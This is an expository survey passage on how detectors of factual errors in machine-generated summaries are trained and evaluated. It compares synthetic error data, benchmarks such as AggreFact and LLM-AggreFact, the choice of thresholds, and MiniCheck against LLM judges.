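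In *Evaluating Factuality in Generation with Dependency-level Entailment*, Goyal and Durrett trained an error detector, DAE, on sentences in which a program had swapped words of the same grammatical type, such as one noun for another. On new sentences with such swaps, DAE judged 98.5% of the dependency arcs correctly. On sentence pairs that differed mainly by synonyms, where every arc was right, it judged only 29.6% correctly. It had apparently learned to treat an unfamiliar word as an error. On arcs from low-ranked paraphrases, it scored 71.6%, slightly below the 72.7% it would have scored by labeling every arc as supported.

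A classifier can also make the opposite mistake and accept whatever the summarizer has copied. Utama and colleagues sorted FactCC's human-labelled sentences by their overlap with the article. In one heavily copied group, a classifier trained with FactCC's data labelled nearly every sentence as consistent, and its balanced accuracy was close to 50%. Such a classifier would easily miss the error in the Virgin Islands sentence, which relates familiar phrases to each other wrongly.

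The error corrector built by Cao and colleagues shows a similar gap when every edit is counted as a flag. It flagged 95% of artificially damaged summaries but only 19 of the 62 real inconsistent sentences (31%). It also edited fewer of the correct texts in the real set, 9% compared with 26% in the artificial set. Part of the fall in sensitivity may therefore reflect a lower overall rate of editing on the real sentences, which were shorter than the full summaries in the artificial test. But sensitivity fell by much more than specificity rose, and Cao and colleagues concluded that their artificial errors did not represent the variety of real ones.

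Balachandran, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2022), in *Correcting Diverse Factual Errors in Abstractive Summarization via Post-Editing*, reached the same conclusion after running this corrector on BART's summaries. The corrector's edits lowered the FactCC score on CNN/DailyMail from 76 to 50, while a DAE-based score did not change. This evidence is weaker because no one checked whether the edits made the summaries worse. FactCC learned to detect swapped names, so it may just have been flagging the corrector's swaps.

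Some newer benchmarks have the same weakness. In *PARALLAX*, Hussain and Kantarcioglu (2026) examined HaluEval, a popular collection of false answers written by ChatGPT. They used ROC-AUC, the probability that a detector ranks a random wrong text as more suspect than a random right one, where 50% is chance. A simple measure of word overlap between the false and correct answers reached 98% without checking any facts. All 22 detectors in the study scored between 43% and 57% on RAGTruth, a set of real errors with human labels. Most of these detectors use a model's internal states instead of comparing two texts, and some had trained on human labels, so artificial training data can't be the only reason they failed.

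### Is XSum or model size to blame?

DAE's 78.7% on the same test set is evidence against defending synthetic data on the grounds that XSum is too difficult, or its labels too noisy, for any detector to do well. Another possible defence is that models with 110 million parameters are too small to learn a general idea of consistency from synthetic data.

Gekhman, Herzig and colleagues (2023) provide a test of both in *TrueTeacher*. They trained two sizes of the language model T5 on data from different sources, using 100,000 examples from each synthetic source. The larger, T5-11B, has 11 billion parameters, about a hundred times as many as Goyal and Durrett's detectors. The table gives ROC-AUC in per cent on the XSum summaries that Maynez and colleagues annotated. ROC-AUC needs no threshold, so a badly chosen threshold can't explain a low score.

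| Training data | T5-base | T5-11B |
|---|---|---|
| FactCC's rules | 62.7 | 55.0 |
| ANLI | 77.0 | 73.9 |
| FactCC's rules and ANLI | 63.2 | 71.5 |
| Machine-written summaries, labelled by a large language model | 78.3 | 76.1 |

T5-11B did worse than T5-base when both were trained only on examples made with FactCC's rules. T5-11B reached 74% to 76% with other training data, so neither its size nor the difficulty of XSum explains its 55% with FactCC's examples. The larger model was hurt less when FactCC's examples were added to ANLI, a set of entailment examples that people wrote to fool existing models. Its score fell by only about 2 points, compared with 14 for T5-base.

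The result is less extreme on other XSum summaries. On two such sets, T5-11B trained on data generated by FactCC's rules scored 67.5% and 72.7%, well above chance but far below the 93.2% and 88.0% it reached with ANLI. The near-chance scores in Goyal and Durrett's study may therefore be partly due to its test set.

ANLI contains no summarizer errors, so its success is hard to explain if training errors must resemble real ones. It may have worked because the people who wrote its examples left fewer traces that give the errors away. But ANLI isn't dependably better. When Utama and colleagues added it to the training data of a RoBERTa classifier, balanced accuracy on FactCC's human-labelled sentences was 53.9%, compared with 73.9% when they added FactCC's data. They used a fixed threshold, which may explain some of the conflict with the ROC-AUC results.

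The machine-written summaries in the last row came from summarizers trained on XSum, so they probably resembled the test summaries in style. One would expect their advantage if a close match between training errors and real errors matters.

Wrong labels are another cause of poor transfer. Some supposed errors are harmless, such as the synonyms among the low-ranked paraphrases. Gekhman and colleagues separated the effect of wrong labels from that of unrealistic texts using the data from *Falsesum*, in which a language model had rewritten parts of human summaries. With the original labels, T5-11B averaged 80.8% across the test sets. Having a large language model relabel the same texts raised this to 85.3%. Replacing the texts with machine-written summaries, while keeping the labels about as inaccurate as before, raised it to 85.5%. For this dataset, better labels helped about as much as more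 realistic texts. The experiment did not include FactCC's data, for which the relative effects may differ.

Developers still rely on synthetic errors, mainly because real ones are expensive to label. *HAD* (2025), which introduced a family of detectors trained largely on synthetic errors, lists the limited variety of those errors as a limitation. But detectors trained on synthetic errors can also catch real ones. In *HalluPeer* (2026), detectors for false statements in peer reviews were trained on errors that a language model had inserted. The best one found all 20 genuine errors that annotators had identified in 1,161 reviews for a 2024 conference, though with so few cases its true sensitivity could be as low as about 85%. It also flagged 22.1% of the reviews without such errors, or about 250, so only around 7% of its flags were correct.

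## AggreFact: the same detectors on older and newer summarizers

A detector that catches one summarizer's real errors may miss those of a newer one. Tang, Goyal and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Understanding Factual Errors in Summarization* by grouping human-labelled summaries by the age of the system that wrote them. On CNN/DailyMail, all nine detectors did worse on the newest group than on the oldest, including those not trained on synthetic errors. The summarizers are now outdated, as are the ChatGPT judges added in a 2023 revision. Later studies have examined how detectors perform when the subject or length of the source changes.

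### Nine datasets, three age groups

The AggreFact benchmark pools nine datasets of CNN/DailyMail and XSum article summaries. Tang and colleagues removed duplicates and settled 100 conflicting labels by hand. They also relabelled one dataset because *SUMMAC* had counted its summaries as inconsistent if they merely left something out.

The oldest group of summaries comes from systems that predate the Transformer, the neural-network design behind today's language models. The middle group comes from early Transformers such as BERTSum and GPT-2. The newest comes from BART, PEGASUS and T5, which learned from large amounts of general text before fine-tuning on summaries.

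Each detector got a separate threshold for every source dataset and summarizer age group, chosen on held-out labelled summaries, so a lower score on the newest group isn't caused by a threshold tuned for older systems. The table gives balanced accuracy on CNN/DailyMail in per cent.

| Detector | Basis | Oldest | Middle | Newest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QAFactEval | Question answering | 80.3 | 69.1 | 61.6 |
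| SummaC-Conv | Entailment model, with a small layer trained on FactCC's synthetic errors | 78.9 | 69.8 | 70.3 |
| SummaC-ZS | Entailment model alone | 76.3 | 76.5 | 63.3 |
| DAE | Human-labelled XSum summaries | 69.7 | 67.9 | 59.4 |
| QuestEval | Question answering | 65.2 | 64.3 | 63.7 |
| ChatGPT, yes or no | Prompt only | 74.3 | 64.5 | 66.2 |

### What explains the decline

Of these detectors, only SummaC-Conv was trained on synthetic errors, and only in its small last layer. It lost 8.6 points between the oldest and newest groups of summarizers, less than QAFactEval (18.7), SummaC-ZS (13.0) or DAE (10.3), so unrealistic training errors can't be the general cause of these drops.

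Differences between annotators might explain part of the drop, since the old and new groups draw on different source datasets. FactCC's test set contains only old systems. FRANK and SummEval allow a fairer comparison because each covers both old and new systems. QAFactEval fell from 77.3% on old systems to 54.7% on new ones in FRANK, and from 81.4% to 65.2% in SummEval. SummaC-ZS fell by 12 and 15 points, respectively. The other two detectors each fell sharply on only one dataset. SummaC-Conv lost 13 points on FRANK but gained 3 on SummEval, while DAE hardly changed on FRANK but dropped from 66.1% to 45.2% on SummEval.

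Small samples probably explain some of this. About 9% of SummEval's summaries are inconsistent, so its 200 newest test summaries may include fewer than 20 inconsistent ones. A third dataset, Polytope, contributes only 34 of the newest test summaries. They all seem to have the same label, since every detector's score on them is a multiple of 1/34, and balanced accuracy means little when there is only one label. Leaving Polytope out changes the newest-group scores of QAFactEval, DAE and the two SummaC detectors by about two points at most, so the decline remains.

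Tang and colleagues attribute the decline to newer systems making subtler errors than older ones, which made obvious errors such as repetition. This is plausible, but they did not test it directly. Repetition isn't an inconsistency under their labelling rules, although a system that repeats itself may also misstate facts.

A change in the types of error is a weaker explanation. On CNN/DailyMail, QAFactEval caught 79% of the summaries whose only error was an added noun phrase, but 52% of those whose only error was misstating what someone did. Additions made up about half of errors and were slightly less common in newer systems. Even if their share had fallen by ten percentage points, QAFactEval's sensitivity would have dropped by less than 3 points. The type labels are also unreliable. Two teams labelled BART's XSum summaries, and one found mostly additions while the other found more distortions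 of the source.

The ChatGPT judges, which needed no training examples, also did worse on newer summarizers. Of the four prompts tested, the yes-or-no prompt in the table did best on the newest group. Asking for reasoning before the answer gave 49.7%, and asking for a score from 0 to 100 gave 48.0%, both no better than chance. These results come from an early-2023 model, so they are weak evidence about current LLM judges, but they show how much a prompt can matter.

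### No simple decline on XSum

On XSum, QAFactEval scored 60.5% on the oldest group and 65.9% on the newest. SummaC-ZS rose from 53.3% to 56.1%, while SummaC-Conv hardly changed, going from 67.5% to 67.0%. The yes-or-no ChatGPT judge did best on the middle group, scoring 69.2%, compared with 60.1% on the oldest and 62.6% on the newest.

The XSum figures leave open whether detectors are less accurate on newer summarizers. All the older summaries in the test come from the set that Maynez and colleagues annotated, and all the newest come from four other datasets, so the test can't separate the effect of different summarizers from the effect of different annotators. Most detectors were also already below 70% on the oldest group, so their scores had less room to fall.

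DAE had the highest score on the newest XSum summaries, 73.1%, but scored 59.4% on the newest CNN/DailyMail summaries. It was trained on human-labelled XSum summaries, and this training carried over much better to other XSum systems than to CNN/DailyMail, as it had in Goyal and Durrett's own tests. Belikova and Rykov describe this as a common trade-off, in which more task-specific training improves a detector's accuracy on familiar data but makes it transfer less well to other data.

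### How pooling hides the problem

Of AggreFact's 3,100 CNN/DailyMail test summaries, 2,166 (70%) come from the oldest systems and 559 (18%) from the newest. An average over all of them therefore mostly measures how well a detector works on summaries from outdated systems.

The effect is large enough to reverse a ranking. If the three groups are weighted by size, QAFactEval averages 75.6% and QuestEval 64.8%, but on the newest group QuestEval is about 2 points ahead. Several detectors had been presented as advances because they did better on *SUMMAC*, which pools its summaries in this way, but Tang and colleagues found no similar gains on summaries from the newest systems.

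The AggreFact paper recommends testing detectors on current systems and adding newer summaries to benchmarks as models improve. It cites a 2022 finding by Goyal, Li and Durrett that existing detectors could not reliably find errors in GPT-3's summaries. A successor benchmark, LLM-AggreFact, has since appeared.

*HalluPeer* provides some evidence that a detector can still work when a different model produces the errors. Its peer-review detectors, trained on errors inserted by Qwen3-32B, were also tested on errors inserted by Mistral-Small-3.1 and Llama-3.3-70B. F1 on the first of its three tasks changed by only 0.01 to 0.02 on average, which shows that the detectors had not just learned one model's style. But all three models followed the same instructions and list of error types, so the test doesn't show that the detectors would catch the errors a better model makes unprompted.

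### Why one threshold does not fit all sources

For every detector that produces a score, the best thresholds were higher on CNN/DailyMail than on XSum in all three summarizer age groups. Even consistent XSum summaries get low scores because their wording is freer, whereas on CNN/DailyMail a small drop in score may indicate an error.

Suppose a detector gives these invented scores to ten summaries:

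| | Consistent | Inconsistent |
|---|---|---|
| CNN/DailyMail | 0.95, 0.90, 0.85, 0.80 | 0.65 |
| XSum | 0.45 | 0.30, 0.25, 0.20, 0.10 |

A threshold of 0.70 classifies all five CNN/DailyMail summaries correctly, and a threshold of 0.40 does the same for XSum. But 0.70 rejects the one good XSum summary, and 0.40 passes the one bad CNN/DailyMail summary. The compromise of 0.55 passes every CNN/DailyMail summary and rejects every XSum summary, so its balanced accuracy is 50% on each.

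But across all ten summaries, the same threshold passes four of the five consistent summaries and flags four of the five inconsistent ones, for a balanced accuracy of 80%. This score reflects the detector's ability to tell the two datasets apart, which doesn't help someone checking summaries from only one of them. AggreFact avoids this problem by reporting results for CNN/DailyMail and XSum separately.

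Tang and colleagues also tested the detectors on the newest summaries with a single threshold per detector, instead of one for each source dataset. On CNN/DailyMail, SummaC-Conv fell from 70.3% to 61.0%, going from the best detector to the worst of the five that don't use ChatGPT. QuestEval rose from 63.7% to 70.2% and became the best. Most of the differences among those five were within the margin of error, so their ranking is uncertain. A single threshold is less flexible, so it is surprising that any detector scored higher with it. The separate thresholds may have fitted chance features of small samples, and the single-threshold scores may benefit from the pooling effect in the example.

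Thresholds carry over even less well to sources other than news. In *Stress Testing Factual Consistency Metrics for Long-Document Summarization*, Mujahid, Wright and Augenstein (2025) scored summaries of science fiction stories, court judgments and computer science papers by comparing each summary sentence with similar passages from the source. Scores from MiniCheck, a newer classifier trained on errors written by language models, averaged 0.60 for the court summaries and 0.19 for the story summaries. That means at most 38% of the story summaries can have reached a threshold of 0.5, although experts wrote them. The study had no human labels to show how many of the low scores were deserved, but it seems unlikely that most of the experts' summaries were wrong.

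A detector's scores also depend on its settings. AlignScore, a detector trained on entailment, question-answering and summarization data, gave the court summaries an average score of 0.36 when it compared them with single source sentences. The average rose to 0.64 when each source sentence was combined with the two sentences before it and the two after it. This change alone would have moved many of the same summaries above a threshold of 0.5.

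*HalluScan* (2026) directly tested whether thresholds transfer between domains, using six methods for detecting hallucinations in chatbot answers. Thresholds tuned on domains with many errors gave an F1 of 0.82 to 0.85 on other such domains but only 0.06 on commonsense questions. The main reason was the error rate, which was 93% for scientific questions and 2.5% for commonsense ones. F1 exaggerates the contrast, because a program that flagged every answer would score 0.96 on the scientific questions and 0.05 on the commonsense ones. The result therefore reflects error rates more than how well the detectors transfer. Belikova and Rykov recommend that studies report how they chose their thresholds along with the scores.

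### New domains

Min, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Multi-dimensional Evaluation of LLM Summarization across Domains and Languages*, collected human labels for summaries in six domains. Six of the eight summarizers were large language models, mostly from 2024, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The table shows how well each detector's scores for the English summaries correlated with human scores. FineSurE is an LLM judge.

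| Detector | News | Medical papers | Government reports | Booking dialogues | Meetings | Interviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| QAFactEval | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0.37 | 0.36 | 0.33 | 0.44 |
| AlignScore | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.63 | 0.28 | 0.56 | 0.51 |
| MiniCheck | 0.59 | 0.75 | 0.56 | 0.36 | 0.41 | 0.42 |
| FineSurE | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.69 | 0.48 | 0.70 | 0.60 |

AlignScore and MiniCheck did better on written sources than on conversations. AlignScore was the best of the four detectors on news but the worst on booking dialogues, so news results would have been a poor basis for choosing a detector for those dialogues. By contrast, FineSurE's correlation was lowest on news and highest on meetings.

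Even these correlations may overstate how well the detectors work, for the same reason that pooling did. One of the eight summarizers was mT5, an older model whose English summaries received human faithfulness scores of only 0% to 34%, depending on the domain. The large language models scored between about 72% and 97%. A detector can raise its correlation just by recognising mT5's output, and the study gives no separate figures for the strong models. The labels may also favour LLM judges, since the annotators saw Llama 3.1's arguments for and against each sentence.

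Sometimes a much simpler measure is good enough. *Real-World Summarization* (2025) found that word overlap correlated well with human judgement in an applied task. That would make sense if good summaries in that task reuse the source's wording, but word overlap wouldn't work for XSum-style summaries.

### Longer documents

Zhong and Litman (2025), in *Discourse-Driven Evaluation*, ran the same detectors on AggreFact's newest group and on several datasets with longer source documents. The table reports ROC-AUC, which doesn't depend on a choice of threshold, as a percentage. MiniCheck appears twice, once scoring the whole summary and once averaging its scores for individual sentences.

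| Source | Average words | MiniCheck, whole | MiniCheck, by sentence | AlignScore | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XSum articles | 361 | 75.0 | 79.6 | 75.7 | 75.4 |
| CNN/DailyMail articles | 519 | 72.6 | 71.0 | 69.5 | 70.5 |
| Groups of news articles | 669 | 48.7 | 57.7 | 46.7 | 51.1 |
| Meetings | 1,139 | 45.3 | 60.7 | 56.5 | 70.2 |
| Government reports | 2,008 | 70.3 | 83.2 | 87.0 | 86.8 |
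| Legal opinions | 2,874 | 61.3 | 61.1 | 73.5 | 67.7 |
| Scientific papers | 4,407 | 61.8 | 78.7 | 77.5 | 67.8 |
| Chemistry papers | 4,612 | 52.9 | 59.7 | 61.0 | 61.5 |

Scores don't fall steadily as sources get longer. Three of the four columns have their highest score on government reports, which are about four times as long as CNN/DailyMail articles. The detectors were close to chance on groups of news articles, which are only slightly longer than a single article. The sets with longer sources have only 50 to 147 summaries each, so differences of a few points mean little, but the differences between government reports and groups of news articles are much larger.

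Part of the problem is the length of the summary rather than the source. MiniCheck was designed for short statements, but the summaries of government reports average 391 words. Scoring the summaries one sentence at a time raised MiniCheck's result by 13 points on those reports and by 17 on the scientific papers. Zhong and Litman then divided the sources at natural breaks instead of at fixed lengths. This raised MiniCheck's sentence-based score on the scientific papers to 85.2%, but lowered it on the groups of news articles from 57.7% to 44.8%.

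*LongNovel* (2026) uses much longer texts, with novel excerpts of about 16,000 to 100,000 tokens. Half of the 600 test summaries are inconsistent. A 7-billion-parameter version of MiniCheck had a balanced accuracy of exactly 50% at the shortest length and 31% at the longest. The benchmark counts invalid outputs as wrong, which may partly explain the 31%.

The LLM judges did much better. GPT-5.2 scored 78.5% at 16,000 tokens and 74.0% at 100,000, though the drop could be chance, with only 100 summaries at that length. Claude Sonnet 4.5 fell from 75.5% to 67.0%. *LongNovel* reports that scores generally fall with length, but DeepSeek-v4-flash rose from 78.5% to 83.0%.

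Training on *LongNovel*'s own examples also helped. With prompting alone, Qwen3-8B, a small open model, scored 56.8% at the shortest length and 48.0% at the longest. After training, it scored 77.3% and 76.0%. None of the training excerpts was longer than about 36,000 tokens, so the improvement carried over to much longer texts.

This result may not carry over to natural errors, because language models inserted many of the benchmark's errors in both the training and test sets. Qwen3-8B scored 57.7% at the shortest length when trained only on machine-written summaries without inserted errors. Adding examples made by a procedure that also produced part of the test set raised its score by 20 points. Some of that gain may come from the model recognising the procedure, as happened with FactCC's rules.

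## MiniCheck: training on errors written by language models

Training on synthetic data can make a small classifier about as good as a large LLM judge at catching real errors. The main evidence is *MiniCheck* (Tang, Laban and Durrett, 2024), which trained a classifier with 770 million parameters on 35,000 examples, 14,000 of them synthetic. On a benchmark without injected errors, the classifier's balanced accuracy was 74.7%, compared with 75.3% for GPT-4, and it cost about 400 times less to run. But a larger successor did much worse than the best LLM judge on claims that take several steps of reasoning to check.

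### Two earlier attempts at realism

Utama and colleagues built the Falsesum dataset in 2022 using a text generator instead of FactCC's rules. They trained a T5 model to fill gaps in human-written summary sentences from a shuffled list of phrases that included the missing ones. To make intrinsic errors, they then removed the correct phrases from the list, so the generator had to fill the gaps with something else. It turned "Two Pennsylvania judges plead guilty to federal fraud charges" into "Many of the children face federal fraud charges". For extrinsic errors, they withheld the correct phrases during training too, so the generator learned to invent phrases.

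The generator doesn't always produce an error, because it sometimes guesses the missing phrase correctly or picks an equivalent one. Utama and colleagues checked 200 of the supposedly false sentences by hand and found that 86% of those meant to contain intrinsic errors were inconsistent, as were 81% of those meant to contain extrinsic errors. Falsesum's labels were also harder to guess from the wording alone. A classifier that never saw the articles got 69% of them right, compared with 82% of FactCC's. A RoBERTa model trained with Falsesum's examples scored 83.5% on FactCC's human-labelled sentences, about 10 points more than with FactCC's own examples.

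However, the improvement did not extend beyond CNN/DailyMail. When Gekhman and colleagues added Falsesum's data to the ANLI training set for T5-11B, average ROC-AUC rose from 81.1% to 87.8% on CNN/DailyMail summaries but fell from 85.0% to 75.4% on XSum.

TrueTeacher uses errors that summarizers make without being told to. Five T5 summarizers of different sizes summarized CNN/DailyMail articles, and a much larger language model, FLAN-PaLM 540B, labelled the 1.4 million summaries. It labelled 68% of the smallest summarizer's output inconsistent, and 14% of the largest one's. Trained on 100,000 of these examples plus ANLI, T5-11B scored 87.9% on CNN/DailyMail and 86.0% on XSum. TrueTeacher was the only dataset in the comparison that improved T5-11B on both, but it had an advantage because its summarizers had been trained on XSum.

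TrueTeacher's labels come from FLAN-PaLM and include its mistakes. Ten researchers checked 100 of the labels and found 11 wrong. The published error rates imply that 10 of the 11 were inconsistent summaries that FLAN-PaLM had labeled consistent. Even so, T5-11B trained on ANLI and the full TrueTeacher dataset did better than FLAN-PaLM, with an average ROC-AUC of 87.8% against 84.9%.

TrueTeacher needs many machine-written texts from the target task. Tang, Laban and Durrett wanted one classifier for many tasks, including answers to questions only specialists would ask, so they could not count on having such texts and generated their examples from scratch.

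### From a claim to a document

MiniCheck judges one sentence, or "claim", at a time. Tang, Laban and Durrett thought that earlier detectors missed individual facts in sentences that contained several, and were poor at combining evidence from different parts of the source. For example, in one summary sentence, airlines blame weather and labour problems beyond their control, "but experts disagree". In the transcript, the expert accepts the excuse about weather and rejects only the one about labour. The sentence is therefore partly wrong, and a detector has to combine two remarks to detect the error.

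The first of their two methods, claim-to-document, starts from about 400 claims from Wikipedia and creates documents to go with them:

1. GPT-3.5 splits the claim into separate facts.
2. For each fact, GPT-4 writes two sentences that support the fact together but not singly.
3. GPT-4 writes a short news-style passage that includes all these sentences without stating the conclusion. This document supports the claim.
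4. GPT-4 writes another passage with one of the sentences left out. The fact that depended on it should now lack support, and so should the claim.
5. The program pairs the documents with the whole claim and with smaller claims that combine some of its facts. It works out each label from the facts that still have support.

One published example starts from a claim that more than 5,000 people from a migrant caravan were staying in Tijuana's stadium, which could hold 3,000. The claim contains two facts, the number of people and the capacity. The full document gives the capacity indirectly, by mentioning that the stadium held 1,500 spectators before a renovation doubled its capacity. The table shows the labels for four documents.

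| Left out of the document | Whole claim | Over 5,000 were staying there | It holds 3,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Supported | Supported | Supported |
| The renovation doubled the capacity | Unsupported | Supported | Unsupported |
| The stadium used to hold 1,500 | Unsupported | Supported | Unsupported |
| The caravan had over 5,000 members | Unsupported | Unsupported | Supported |

The number 3,000 doesn't appear in any of the four documents, so searching for it is useless. To label the last column correctly, a classifier has to check for both the old capacity and the doubling.

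### From a document to claims

The documents GPT-4 writes may differ from those a classifier is used on, so the second method, document-to-claim, starts from about 300 real news articles. A program splits each article into three parts, and GPT-4 summarizes each part in one sentence of at most 15 words. The program then deletes the sentences in each part one at a time. After each deletion, GPT-4 checks which facts in the summary sentence the remaining text still supports, and the program derives the labels from these checks.

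The program also pairs each summary sentence with the other two parts of the article. News stories often repeat their main points in different words, so another part may support the sentence fully, partly or not at all. These pairs are harder to judge because GPT-4 did not write the summary sentence from that part.

### Why nearly identical examples help

FactCC's program altered the sentence under test, so a classifier could infer the label from traces of the alteration. In MiniCheck's data, the same claim appears with both labels, and the correct one depends only on the document. General similarity between claim and document also helps little, because all four Tijuana documents are about people camping in the stadium. In the second method, two documents may differ by only one deleted sentence.

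Some shortcuts probably remain. In the table, the whole claim is unsupported in three of the four rows, because it is unsupported whenever any of its facts is. The claim about the 5,000 people is supported in three of the four. Someone who knew these proportions could label 8 of the 12 examples correctly from the claims alone. Tang, Laban and Durrett did not train a classifier on only the claims, as Utama and colleagues had done with FactCC's data, so it is unclear how well a claim's length predicts its label in the full training set.

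Another limitation is that the unsupported examples come from removing evidence. None are deliberately written to distort what the document says, like the summary in which Mexico was accused of "using" a North Korean ship. A classifier that requires evidence for every fact should reject such claims too, but the synthetic data contains few examples of them. The ANLI examples, which include contradictions, may partly compensate.

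### How wrong labels get in

The claim-to-document method requires GPT-4 to write pairs of sentences that are both necessary. In 53% of cases, GPT-4 judged that the claim was still supported after one sentence was removed, and the researchers discarded these documents. They had GPT-4 check short texts, such as the remaining sentence together with the claim's other facts, because it is more accurate on those than on whole documents. This leaves some room for error, since the new passage might imply the missing fact in a way that the short check can't detect.

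In the document-to-claim method, the labels depend on GPT-4's reading of real text. One published example is a summary sentence about production delays and postponed films dashing "2024 box-office hopes", at a possible cost of $500 million. The program labelled it as supported. That label is doubtful at best, because the article estimates what the postponed films would have earned in 2023, while the sentence reads as though the money was lost in 2024.

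Tang, Laban and Durrett labelled 40 examples from each method without seeing the program's labels, then settled their disagreements. The program's labels were right for 80% of the claim-to-document examples and 78% of the document-to-claim examples, though with such small samples either figure could be off by about 12 points. The task was also hard for people, as each annotator's first answers matched the final verdicts on average only 85% of the time for the first method and 88% for the second. These labels look no more accurate than those of Falsesum or TrueTeacher, so clean labels are unlikely to explain MiniCheck's results.

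### Results on natural errors

The training set combines 7,000 examples from each method with 21,000 ANLI examples that earlier entailment models had misclassified. Tang, Laban and Durrett counted ANLI's neutral pairs as unsupported. The best version of MiniCheck is a fine-tuned Flan-T5-large, an instruction-following version of T5. They trained it on the examples with real articles last, which worked better than mixing all the examples together.

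For testing, they assembled LLM-AggreFact, a collection of ten human-labelled datasets with about 13,000 test claims. Two contain the newest CNN/DailyMail and XSum summaries from AggreFact. Most of the others contain summaries of interviews and meetings, or answers from chatbots and search engines. One consists of claims that people wrote on Wikipedia. Tang, Laban and Durrett left out HaluEval and another popular dataset, SummEdits, because language models had been instructed to insert errors into those texts.

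Each detector used the midpoint of its score range as the threshold for all ten datasets. The table gives average balanced accuracy in per cent and the cost of running the whole test.

| Detector | Fine-tuning examples | Balanced accuracy | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | Prompt only | 75.3 | $107 |
| MiniCheck | 35,000 | 74.7 | $0.24 |
| Claude 3 Opus | Prompt only | 74.1 | $165 |
| AlignScore | 4,700,000 | 70.4 | $0.20 |
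| SummaC-ZS | 371,000 | 67.9 | $0.85 |
| DAE | 95,000 | 64.9 | $0.26 |
| Flan-T5-large trained on ANLI | 163,000 | 61.4 | $0.24 |

MiniCheck beat AlignScore by 4.3 points with less than 1% as much fine-tuning data, but it is also about twice as large, which may account for some of the difference. Training AlignScore's model further on the 14,000 synthetic examples, without changing its size, raised its score from 70.4% to 72.7%.

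With a score of 74.7%, MiniCheck would pass about a quarter of unsupported claims if its sensitivity and specificity were equal. Its scores ranged from 59.0% on ExpertQA, a set of answers to specialists' questions, to 86.2% on Reveal, a set of reasoning steps checked against Wikipedia. None of the detectors scored above 60% on ExpertQA, so problems with its labels or documents may explain the low scores there.

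Scoring each fact separately did not help further. When GPT-3.5 split each sentence into its facts and MiniCheck scored them individually, MiniCheck's average fell from 74.7% to 73.3%. GPT-4's score as a judge rose by only 0.3 points. Splitting also made the checks two to four times as expensive. MiniCheck had already been trained to check several facts at once, and a single sentence is much shorter than the long summaries on which sentence-by-sentence scoring had helped.

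### What the synthetic examples contributed

Without the synthetic examples, the same model trained on the 21,000 ANLI examples scored 59.9%, so the synthetic data seems to add 14.8 points. When the threshold was tuned for each dataset, the gap shrank to 6 points, with 69.1% for the version without synthetic data and 75.1% for the full version. The synthetic examples therefore made the model somewhat better at telling supported claims from unsupported ones, but more than half of the gain came from shifting its scores so that 0.5 became a sensible threshold. This shift helps users who have no labelled examples for tuning a threshold.

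Either method alone produced most of the improvement. Adding only the claim-to-document examples to ANLI gave 71.5%, and adding only the document-to-claim examples gave 72.7%.

There is less evidence that the elaborate construction was necessary. Tang, Laban and Durrett also tried simpler recipes, including one in which GPT-4 just edited an error into a correct summary sentence. A model trained on 7,000 of those examples did worse than chance on held-out examples from the claim-to-document method. But that test used synthetic examples, and Goyal and Durrett had shown how poorly such tests predict performance on real errors. The paper gives no LLM-AggreFact scores for the simpler recipes, so they might have worked nearly as well there.

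### Claims that take several steps to check

The company Bespoke Labs later trained a larger version, Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B, on synthetic data from Llama 3.1 405B, using its own undisclosed methods to select the data. The model ranked first on LLM-AggreFact's *A Leaderboard for Grounded Factuality*, which covers models up to mid-2024 and adds an eleventh dataset, RAGTruth. It scored 77.4%, ahead of Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 77.2% and GPT-4o at 75.9%.

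Seo, Han and colleagues (2025) also tested this model on two harder datasets in *Verifying the Verifiers*. Hover contains claims that combine facts from several Wikipedia articles. CoverBench contains complex claims from nine sources, some about financial tables or structured data. The strongest competitor was o1, an OpenAI reasoning model from 2024, with nine worked examples in its prompt. The table gives macro F1 in per cent, after Seo and colleagues corrected or removed doubtful labels.

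| Detector | LLM-AggreFact sample | CoverBench | Hover |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1 with worked examples | 85.4 | 75.1 | 85.3 |
| MiniCheck-7B | 82.0 | 59.3 | 74.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B trained on ANLI | 80.8 | 58.5 | 75.6 |
| ClearCheck (the same, plus multi-step examples) | 81.1 | 66.0 | 81.0 |

MiniCheck-7B was only 3.4 points behind o1 on the LLM-AggreFact sample, but 10.4 points behind on Hover and 15.8 on CoverBench. Its training examples require it to combine two sentences from one short document, which is probably too little training for longer chains of reasoning.

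Seo and colleagues provided such practice by generating 25,200 multi-step examples with Llama 3.1 405B. The model takes a fact from a Wikipedia article, such as that computers can execute programs. It then generates a related question, such as what a program is, and answers it from a second article. Several rounds of this produce a chain of facts with supporting documents, and the model combines the facts into one statement. The procedure makes the statement unsupported by removing some of the documents or changing a detail.

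Adding these examples closed about half the gap between the 8B model and o1 on both hard datasets. The cleaned samples contain only 238 claims from CoverBench and 281 from Hover, so the exact gains are uncertain. Some of the gain on Hover may come from its close resemblance to the new training examples, which also link facts across Wikipedia articles. The resemblance is less obvious for CoverBench, so the 7.5-point gain there is more encouraging. The score on the LLM-AggreFact sample barely changed.

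Llama 3.1 8B, in the third row of the table, had no synthetic errors in its training data, yet it came within about a point of MiniCheck-7B on all three datasets. This is surprising because removing the synthetic examples greatly reduced performance in the original MiniCheck study. One possible reason for the difference is that Llama 3.1 8B is a much stronger base model than Flan-T5-large. It was also trained on answers and written reasoning that Llama 3.1 405B had produced for the ANLI examples. MiniCheck's synthetic data may therefore add less to a newer model than it did to an older one.

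### Newer classifiers

Small classifiers have continued to compete with LLM judges. Si, Wang and colleagues (2025) report in *FaithLens* that their 8B classifier outperformed o3 and GPT-5.2 on average across the eleven LLM-AggreFact datasets and Hover. To build its training data, they had DeepSeek-V3.2 write an explanation and a verdict for each example in an existing synthetic dataset, then dropped the examples where its verdict differed from the existing label. They then used reinforcement learning to reward both correct verdicts and explanations that helped a weaker model reach the right verdict.

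LLM judges had improved too. In the same comparison, GPT-4o averaged 76.1% and o3 averaged 82.1%, while DeepSeek-V3.2 averaged 84.4% when it reasoned before answering. Matching GPT-4 was an achievement for a small classifier in 2024, but it would no longer be one.

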